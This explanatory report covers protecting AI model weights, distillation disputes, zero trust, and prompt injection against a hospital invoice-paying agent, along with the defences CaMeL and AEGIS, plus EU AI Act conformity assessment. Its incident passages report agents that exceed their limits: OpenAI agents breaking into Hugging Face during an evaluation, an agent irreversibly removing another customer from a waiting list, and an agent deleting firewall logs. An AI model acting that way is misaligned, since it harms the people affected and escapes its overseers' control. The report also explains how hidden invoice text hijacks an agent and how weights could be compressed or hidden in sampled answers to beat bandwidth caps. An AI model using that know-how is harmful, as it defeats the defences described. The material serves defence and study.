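By their own accounts, leading laboratories do some of this. In June 2024 OpenAI described multi-party approval for access to stored weights, time-limited permissions for staff, and a block on outbound connections except to listed addresses. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun to limit outbound bandwidth. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops, which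 would not meet SL2.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

Weights are unusual among secrets in being very large, which gives the defender an advantage. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about 1 TB. Suppose the provider caps outbound traffic at 10 GB a day:

days to copy = size of the copy ÷ traffic the thief can use each day = 1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB = 100

The delay gives the provider time to notice the theft. If the provider has a 1% chance of detecting it on any given day, a thief who needs 100 days has a 37% chance of finishing undetected (0.99^100). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for caps built into the hardware, which keep working even if the attacker evades detection.

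A thief can compress the weights before stealing them. Models often work fairly well at 4 bits per weight, which would halve the time to 50 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compressed models much further. A compressed model normally has to run efficiently straight away, but a thief can spend time and money repairing a damaged copy later. The researchers replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a shared list of patterns, then did the same with the remaining errors. This reduced a 1.5-billion-weight model to 1.15 bits per weight. After they retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used, its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower than the original's.

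At that rate, a trillion weights would fit into 144 GB. Copying them would take about 14 days, and the thief's chance of finishing undetected would rise to 87%. Nobody knows whether the largest models would still perform well after this much compression. A model with 7 billion weights scored 48.5% on the same test at 1.52 bits per weight, compared with the roughly 70% its makers report for the original. However, Brown and colleagues gave the compressed model only a twentieth as much retraining, and they found signs that larger models compress more easily. Providers would therefore be unwise to rely on the 100-day figure.

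The cap has to apply to all outbound traffic together. If the provider limits each of ten connections to 10 GB a day, a thief who uses all ten can move the compressed copy in about a day and a half.

A thief who controls the server can also hide the weights in ordinary answers. A language model usually has several plausible next words and normally picks one at random. The thief's software instead picks the word that encodes the next few bits of the weights, and an accomplice with a customer account decodes the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning answers on a separate trusted server with the same random seed. An honest server would nearly always have chosen the same words. In the researchers' test on a model with 30 billion weights, this slowed the leak at least 200-fold. They estimate that a theft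 that would take about a day from a busy server would take more than 200 days. Compressing the weights sevenfold would cut that to about a month.

For SL4, RAND suggests a far tighter cap than 10 GB a day. It gives the example of 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 50 GB for this model. At that rate, even the compressed copy would take nearly three years to extract. RAND also advises assuming that a useful copy could be a tenth of the full size or less.

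However, customers need the same connection. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, about 30 KB. A 10 GB cap would then serve about 330,000 users a day, and the SL4 cap fewer than 5,000. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them an extremely useful protection with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to the service. The *SL5 Standard* suggests reducing the traffic, for example by removing the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the protected area.

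An employee who can read the weights and bring in a portable drive can leave with 1 TB the same day without using the network. At SL3, therefore, nobody has direct read access, and at SL4 staff remove or glue up the USB ports. For researchers who need flexible access, RAND suggests quotas of around 1 GB of output a month for perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who took over all 50 could remove the compressed copy in three months, so the quotas also need an overall limit.

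### What permitted queries give away

A customer who sends the hosted model a question is allowed to have the answer, and every answer carries some information about the model. Distillation trains another model on such answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of a model from Alibaba. If each answer was 10 KB long, the 5,000 answers came to 50 MB, or 0.5% of one day's traffic under the 10 GB cap. Distillation can transfer selected skills but not a leading model's full capabilities.

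US agencies say Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers that hide the customer's identity, proxies that get around regional restrictions, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers.

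A gateway that checks one request at a time would probably let most of these through, because each comes from a working account within its limits. The agencies recommend looking for patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and sharing the findings between companies. They also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, which could harm the hospital. A vendor that sends many hospitals' questions through one account, in 14 languages, might look suspicious, and patients would then get worse answers without being told.

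China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond. The White House had already accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable 5 went public only two weeks before K3. That is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough for some late fine-tuning. Other critics said the US had offered no evidence and that a model's output is not subject to copyright.

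The September advisory names the American models involved but doesn't include the underlying account records. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Distillation itself is in little doubt, since Chinese researchers describe it in their own papers and Chinese officials defended it to US counterparts in July as a standard technique. The dispute is over its scale and importance. A US official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

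Some secrets are small enough to leak without any query. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal how a company trains its models.

### Does zero trust reduce breaches?

The case for zero trust rests mainly on surveys and design arguments. In IBM's 2021 study of more than 500 organisations, the average data breach cost $3.28 million at those with a mature zero trust programme and $5.04 million at those with none. But every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches. Organisations that can afford a mature programme probably also have better security in other ways.

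The US government has been adopting zero trust for years, but its published reviews mostly track how far adoption has progressed. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 report from Congress's audit office, concludes that federal agencies have not yet fully addressed zero trust guidance. The Defense Department set a target of fiscal year 2027, with a roadmap of 152 activities. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) covers a reported breach of the Air Force's Cloud One platform, after which experts described zero trust as a moving target. One breach is weak evidence against a design that assumes attackers will get in. A better measure would be how much attackers could reach once inside, compared with what they could reach in similar networks of the older design.

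There is even less evidence for AI systems. Campbell's architecture is a proposal illustrated with a scenario, and RAND's levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

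## What changes when an AI agent is the one asking for access?

Suppose the hospital's finance office uses an AI agent to pay small supplier invoices. The agent opens each invoice, finds the matching purchase order and sends the payment through the bank's payment service. One day it opens a $1,840 invoice from a company that repairs infusion pumps. An attacker who broke into the company's email has added a line of white text on the white page. A clerk would not notice the line, but the agent reads it. The line falsely states that the company has changed banks and gives instructions to pay a new account, which belongs to the attacker.

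Prompt injection can hijack an AI agent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call the result a hijacked authorised agent. Authentication and permissions do not stop such an agent, because it has a valid identity and asks only for things its user is allowed to do.

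### Following the payment

The agent runs under the login of the clerk who set it up. The gateway in front of the payment service passes the agent's request to the policy decision point, which confirms that the login is valid, that the server has its latest patches, that the clerk may pay invoices of up to $5,000 and that the time of day is normal. These checks all work as designed, but none of them covers the account number, so the decision point approves the request and the attacker receives $1,840.

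The hospital could first give the agent its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly hand agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. If the agent has its own certificate, linked to the clerk's identity, the payment still goes through, but the log shows that the agent made it on the clerk's behalf. The hospital can also shut the agent out without locking out the clerk.

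Next, the hospital could replace the agent's standing access with a credential for one task. The payment service would accept it once, within ten minutes, for invoice 4471 and no more than $1,840. Extensions to OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, already support much of this. One lets a credential carry detailed conditions, and another ties it to a key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. The injected text could no longer cause a payment of $5,000 or a second payment, but the attacker would still get $1,840.

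Agents also pass work to each other. The hospital might have one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them, with a rule that each handover can remove rights but never add any:

rights of the second agent ⊆ rights of the first agent ⊆ rights of the clerk

The clerk's main agent gives the reading agent permission to open one file and the paying agent permission to make one payment. An injection that takes over the reading agent can't make a payment directly, but the reading agent's job is to report the account number, and the injection makes it report the attacker's. The paying agent never sees the invoice and pays the account it was given.

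Narrowing rights does help against a related problem called the confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because every entry shows the agent's identity. If requests from the tool had carried only the tool's rights, the attacker would have gained very little.

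A check on each tool call stops the payment. A tool call is the structured message a model sends to request an action from a program, in this case `pay(invoice=4471, amount=1840, account=...9910)`. The gateway looks up the purchase order, finds the supplier, and compares the account number with the one in the hospital's supplier register. The numbers differ, so it blocks the call. This works without detecting the injection or reading the invoice, and it would also catch a digit the agent had misread. The hospital could get the same protection by writing the registered account number into the one-task credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes this kind of action control, which applies when an agent acts, from control over which data the agent can open.

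The check works only if the register is accurate and the agent can't edit it. Otherwise an attacker could use the injected text to instruct the agent to change the register first. Suppliers also change banks, so a gateway that refused every new account would leave real bills unpaid. The hospital therefore needs the gateway to be able to refer a request to a person, as well as allow or deny it. The gateway holds the payment while a clerk phones the supplier on the number in the register, not the one on the invoice. The Australian guidance recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could add a line to the white text saying that this payment needs no approval.

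| Change, added to those above it | What the injected text can still achieve | Does the attacker get the money? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any payment the clerk may make | Yes |
| Separate identity for the agent | The same, but the log names the agent | Yes |
| Credential for one task | One payment of up to $1,840 | Yes |
| Delegation that only narrows rights | The same, but the reading agent can't make the payment itself | Yes |
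| Check on the call and its arguments | A refused payment | No |
| Referral to a person | A delay while the clerk phones the supplier | Not if the clerk makes the call |

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The gateway could check the account number because the hospital had a register to compare it with. Other arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the name of a file to share, often have no such register. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, instead tracks where each value came from.

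*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the call, the arguments and their labels against a policy that allows or denies the call.

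For the pump invoice, the plan would be to open the file, extract the account number and amount, and pay. The white text can't add a step, such as emailing the hospital's accounts to the attacker, because the plan was complete before anything opened the file. The text can still change the account number that the second model extracts. An earlier design by the programmer Simon Willison also separated planning from reading but didn't track values, so this attack would succeed against it. CaMeL labels the number as coming from the invoice, and a policy that accepts only account numbers from the register blocks the payment.

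The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and email in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while performing comparably on the tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves report that the agent solved 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence. The agent therefore solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks with CaMeL, a reduction that many hospitals would accept for payments.

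These results depend on policies that somebody has to write for each tool. If the white text changed the amount to $4,840 and no policy compared it with the purchase order, CaMeL would send the larger sum to the right supplier. CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so its protection doesn't depend on how the model was trained. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers it well suited to companies that can't retrain the models they use, but criticises the choice of Python because several features of the language make plans difficult to analyse in advance, which rules out strong guarantees about where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. A hospital could use such a rule to require a delivery check before every payment.

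CaMeL suits jobs that a model can plan without seeing the data. A request to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" is much harder, because the steps depend on the emails, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

### Watching what the agent does

Li and colleagues assume that some injections will always succeed, so their system, AEGIS, looks for the effects. It protects agents on the shared supercomputers that researchers use to analyse large datasets. Each agent gets a profile that lists the folders, network addresses and tools its task requires, and limits running time and the amount of data the agent may send out. The user can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model draft one from the task description.

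A monitor in each computer's operating system records when the agent opens a file, connects to the network or starts a program. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the report with the profile. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end its job and revoke its credentials.

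The researchers tried four attacks. In the first, they hid instructions in a shared data file, and in the second, in a temporary folder on a machine used by several people. In the third, a compromised tool returned the instructions. In the fourth, one hijacked agent left data in a shared folder for another to send out. AEGIS detected every attack in all three runs, typically after half a second, by which time between 50 and 519 bytes had leaked. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time.

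On recordings of the same four attacks, a network filter for sensitive data, a file-access audit and a strict sandbox each caught two. A system that looked for unusual behaviour by individual agents caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms on six legitimate workflows.

The test was small, and the people who designed AEGIS also designed the attacks. When they switched off any one of four specialised checks, one attack got through, and when they left only a list of permitted folders, all four did. AEGIS might therefore miss a fifth kind of attack that nobody had written a check for. The six workflows contained only 42 actions, so the absence of false alarms is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7% per action. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day could set off up to about 70 false alarms. Although 519 bytes is a negligible part of a genetic dataset, it is enough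 to hold a password.

AEGIS would probably not prevent the $1,840 loss. The agent opens a permitted file, contacts the usual payment service and sends very little data, and the bank may have accepted the payment before the next report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS contains an attack but does not prevent its first step. AEGIS would help more if the white text told the agent to copy the payroll files, because those files would be outside the agent's profile and copying them takes time.

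### What governments recommend

The Australian guidance is a joint publication by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. It recommends most of the changes in the invoice example, including a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, credentials that expire when the job is done, and a central policy decision for each request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

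The agencies are stricter about which tasks agents should do, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. A hospital that followed this advice would probably have a clerk approve the payments, however good the gateway was. The agencies also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. This is a serious problem for a buyer who wants evidence that a vendor's protections work.

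NIST is working on more detailed advice. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents within an organisation. The candidates include OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework for issuing identities to running programs. The paper leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and much of it consists of questions. One is how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Another is how to handle an agent that combines data from several sources, because the result may be more sensitive than any single source and the user may not be entitled to see it.

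*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. According to the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback. The final product will be a practice guide based on working examples built in NIST's laboratories. For now, a hospital can ask an agent vendor to use the existing standards, but it has no finished NIST guide to cite in the contract.

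### Should a language model make the decision?

Somebody has to write the policies that a decision point applies, and a request may fit none of them. Some researchers therefore propose to let language models decide. In Roy and colleagues' design, a coordinating agent receives each access request and consults specialised agents, which look up the relevant policies before answering. Three core agents cover identity, certificates and threats, and a refusal by any one that is consulted ends the matter. If none refuses, supporting agents assess matters such as the condition of the device. Each agent consulted gives a trust score *s* and a confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1, and the system calculates a weighted average:

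T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

It grants access if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.85 for classified systems.

In a test on 160 invented requests, half of which it should have refused, the system got 95% right. It wrongly allowed three requests and wrongly refused five. A conventional program with the same policies written as fixed rules got all 160 right. On one request, the program took 0.7 milliseconds and the language models took 46 seconds. Another request took the models more than two minutes. The models ran without a graphics processor, so better hardware should reduce the delay considerably.

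Roy and colleagues argue that language models can handle new threats and explain their decisions in plain language. The test can't show whether the models handle new threats, because the requests varied only in conditions that the fixed rules already covered. A fairer test would include requests that no rule covered, with experts deciding the right answers beforehand.

The main objection is that an attacker can manipulate the deciding model too. If the hospital asked a model whether to approve the pump payment and showed it the invoice as evidence, the white text could add that the finance director had already confirmed the new account. Roy and colleagues did not test their system against prompt injection, and they acknowledge that it puts request details directly into the agents' prompts. They argue that a single compromised agent could block access but never grant it. But all the agents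 in their prototype are the same model with different instructions, so text that misleads one might well mislead the others.

A safer arrangement would let the model make decisions stricter but never looser. Fixed rules would first reject anything forbidden. The model could then refer an odd-looking payment to a clerk, but it could not approve one that the rules had rejected. If an attacker fooled the model, the hospital would still have the protection of the fixed rules. False alarms would still take up the clerks' time.

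### Too many approvals, and harm within the rules

Suppose the agent handles 200 invoices a day and makes six tool calls for each. A clerk who had to approve every call would spend nearly seven hours a day on 1,200 approvals, at 20 seconds each. Few people would read the last few hundred carefully. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send someone approval requests until the person taps "allow" to make them stop. If the gateway sent the clerk only payments to unfamiliar accounts, and these made up 1% of invoices, the clerk would review two a day and have time to phone both suppliers.

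NIST mentions that having a person approve a plan for the whole task in advance can also reduce the number of requests. This works well when the plan contains everything that matters. But a clerk who approved "pay invoice 4471" in advance would not have seen the attacker's account number, because the agent found it only when it opened the file.

Paying an invoice is a narrow task, and a few rules cover most of what can go wrong. Rules are much harder to write for an agent organising a medical conference, because the agent may need to email strangers, sign up for services and spend money in ways nobody listed beforehand. If the hospital grants only the access it can foresee the agent needing, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, but broad access lets a prompt injection do far more damage.

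Agents can also cause harm without exceeding their permissions. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad rights to change files. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, along with any evidence of a break-in. Allowing only the IT team to instruct the agent would have prevented this, as would barring it from touching logs. Even without such a request, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

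Tight permissions may not contain a capable agent. NIST warns that an agent may exploit a software flaw or use forgotten credentials to gain more access than anyone gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a less dramatic incident, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. If the hospital's chatbot were allowed to rebook appointments, it might similarly cancel one patient's scan because another had asked for an earlier one. The gateway could prevent this by checking that every appointment the chatbot cancels belongs to the patient in the conversation, but someone would have to think of that rule and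 write it before the chatbot went live.

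## How does conformity assessment work under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to meet written requirements and undergo a conformity assessment before anyone sells them or puts them to use in the EU. In July 2026 the EU amended the procedure through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text.

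Suppose an EU hospital wants to buy three AI products. The first ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The second recognises dementia patients on corridor cameras, so that staff can stop them from wandering out of the building. The third is an infusion pump with a model that adjusts the dose. The first two are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment and remote biometric identification. The pump is high-risk because a failure of its AI would endanger patients and because medical device law already requires an outside assessment of the pump. An appointment chatbot or an invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so its vendor would not have to go through conformity assessment.

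The provider, which is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, is responsible for the conformity assessment. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, covering risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems.

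### A recruitment tool

The provider of the recruitment tool assesses it alone, under a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

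Most of the evidence is in the technical documentation, where the provider has to explain what the tool is for, what it optimises, where the training data came from and how people labelled it. The provider must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and give the tool's accuracy for the groups it will be used on. If the provider trained the tool on past hiring decisions, the documentation should show how the provider tested for discrimination, for example against older applicants. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

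The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance, and must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It puts the CE marking on the tool and registers the tool in an EU database. Some assessments involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by an EU member state to carry out assessments that EU law requires. In those cases, the notified body's identification number follows the CE marking. The hospital's recruitment tool will have no such number, because the Act prescribes internal control for every use on the Annex III list except biometrics. The provider can also hire an outside auditor, but the audit has no status under this procedure.

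### A biometric identification system

The provider of the camera system may also be able to assess it alone, but only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards drafted at the European Commission's request. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if the standards bodies refuse the work, miss the deadline or produce inadequate standards.

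The provider must use a notified body if no standard or common specifications exist, if it has not fully applied an existing standard, or if it has not applied available common specifications. If the Commission approved a standard with a restriction, the provider needs an outside assessment of the restricted part. These requirements do not apply to a system that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scanner that unlocks a pharmacy for its staff, because it is not on the biometric list.

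Annex VII sets out the procedure that notified bodies follow. The provider may choose any notified body but must declare that it has not applied to another at the same time. Notified bodies must also tell each other about refusals, so a provider cannot hide a refusal from the next body it applies to. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

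The notified body first examines the quality management system, then the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, which may be provided remotely. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out its own. For the hospital's cameras, it might run the system on footage the provider has never seen and count how often the system misses patients with darker skin.

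A notified body can access the trained model, including its weights, only after it has tried all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity, found them insufficient and given reasons for its request. Trade secret law also applies to that access. An assessor without access can still learn most about accuracy by running the system, but it needs another way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the provider sells.

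If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that is valid for up to four years. If it fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically, can visit the premises where the provider develops its systems, and may run further tests. The recruitment tool gets no such outside checks unless a market surveillance authority decides to examine it.

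### AI inside a regulated product

The pump's manufacturer follows the procedure it already uses for medical devices, with the AI Act's requirements added. One notified body can therefore assess the pump and its model together. The notified body has the same powers to see the data, demand tests and, as a last resort, examine the model.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. A manufacturer that puts high-risk AI in such a product keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The 2026 amendments make clear that adding high-risk AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body.

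| | Recruitment tool | Camera system | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Internal control (Annex VI) | Internal control if standards or common specifications are applied; otherwise Annex VII | Medical device procedure plus the AI Act's requirements |
| Who assesses | Provider | Provider or notified body | Notified body |
| Can an outsider demand the training data before sale? | No | Only under Annex VII | Yes |
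| Requirements apply from | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The amendments also let notified bodies for medical devices and other listed products assess the AI in those products for now, under certain conditions, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028, and most of the AI Act will not apply to machinery directly. For other products, the Commission can lift AI Act duties that duplicate equally protective product rules.

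### What a harmonised standard adds

A requirement such as human oversight leaves a lot open to interpretation. For example, a provider has to decide whether the hospital's recruiter must read every rejected application or only be able to do so. A standard can turn such questions into steps that a provider can follow and an assessor can check.

Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. In practice, according to the Commission, public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. A provider may choose not to follow the standards, but it must describe its own solution in detail and persuade the authorities that the solution is good enough.

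The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment itself. EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was ready first. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on July 12, 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, after the Commission cited it.

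CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that EN 18286 supports Article 17. The October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on staff competence, data management, testing, suppliers and changes to AI systems. It also covers monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, the subjects of Articles 72 and 73. The Commission wanted a new standard because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, has different aims from Article 17.

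EN 18286 does not cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so the recruitment tool's provider could follow it fully and still sell a tool that ranks applicants badly. Following it also does not exempt the camera system's provider from using a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for the system, not for the company. Even the standard's legal effect on Article 17 is uncertain, because Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 is in a different section of the Act. An authority would probably still find it hard to fault a provider that had followed the standard.

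The standards on risk management (prEN 18228), cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and conformity assessment are still drafts, and following a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The risk management standard was still a working draft when CEN sent EN 18286 out for comment in October 2025. The Commission must also review each finished standard before citing it, which took about three months for EN 18286. At that pace, a standard adopted after early September 2027 would miss the first deadline for high-risk systems.

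Standards committees may end up settling questions that are not purely technical, such as how much a recruitment tool's scores may differ between men and women. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is. If the Commission finds that the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights, it can adopt common specifications instead, but only if it has not cited a standard for the same requirements and does not expect to cite one soon.

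### Why the dates moved

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. The amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The main reasons the European Parliament and Council gave were that the standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Keeping the original schedule would have raised providers' costs, since each would have had to interpret the requirements on its own.

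A provider that sells at least one copy of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without assessment, unless its design changes significantly. If the recruitment tool's provider makes its first sale in November 2027, it could sell thousands of identical copies in 2028. The rule gives providers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the product safer. It is debatable whether retraining a model on new data changes its design. The exemption ends on August 2, 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so a tool sold to public hospitals might have to comply by then.

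### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which requires a software bill of materials for most connected products, can also help a provider comply with the AI Act. If a high-risk system falls under both laws and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, Article 42(3) treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The recruitment tool's provider could then use the same security evidence for both laws. This would be convenient because the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin nine days after the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems.

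The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amendments repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. It applies only to the extent that the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the AI Act's security requirement. An authority could reasonably ask whether the declaration deals with attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data, as well as flaws in ordinary software libraries. The rule does not cover accuracy, robustness or data quality, so a provider with perfect security evidence still has to show that the tool ranks nurses properly. The pump's manufacturer cannot use the rule because medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

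### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider has to assess a system again after a substantial modification. This is a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

| Change to the recruitment tool | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, within limits set out in the original documentation | No | The provider planned it |
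| An unplanned new model that gives older applicants lower scores | Yes | It affects compliance |
| Using the tool to decide promotions | Yes | It changes the intended purpose |
| Clearer wording on the results page | No | It affects neither compliance nor purpose |

The first row depends on a special rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must decide on the changes during the original assessment and describe them in the technical documentation, along with how it will keep the system compliant. For the recruitment tool, the documentation might specify which new applications the tool will learn from, how accurate it must remain, and what the provider will do if the scores of different groups diverge.

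If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell it about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The recruitment tool's provider decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment. It could write a plan so vague, such as "periodic improvements to the model", that almost any retraining would fit, and people outside the company might not notice. A useful plan sets measurable limits on changes.

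### Why general-purpose models are outside the procedure

The Act applies conformity assessment to high-risk systems, and a system is high-risk because of a particular intended use. A large language model that can summarise a report, write code or rank job applicants therefore does not go through the procedure, however capable it is. An assessor can check whether a recruitment tool is accurate enough for recruitment, but a model that thousands of companies use for different jobs has no single use to assess it against.

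Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Chapter V of the Act, and the Commission supervises them directly. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations is presumed to be in this category. Providers can follow a code of practice to help them comply, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

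A company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model has to assess the complete tool, including the model's effect on its results, and this takes information that only the model's supplier has. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The agreement should also require the supplier to give notice of changes to a hosted model, because they could alter the tool's results after the company has signed its declaration of conformity.

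If the same company makes both an AI model and a system based on it, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the system, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The AI Office is also responsible for any third-party assessment of such a system before it goes on sale, but must pass the work to a notified body.

### Is self-assessment enough?

The Commission can extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to the other uses in Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Limited capacity is the main practical argument for self-assessment. Few assessors have tested machine-learning systems, and if every tool for recruitment, credit scoring and university admissions needed an outside assessor, useful products could wait months for an assessment that might not be very good. The provider also knows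 its own system best. It has to meet the same requirements whoever does the checking, and authorities can fine it or order the product off the market if its declaration is wrong.

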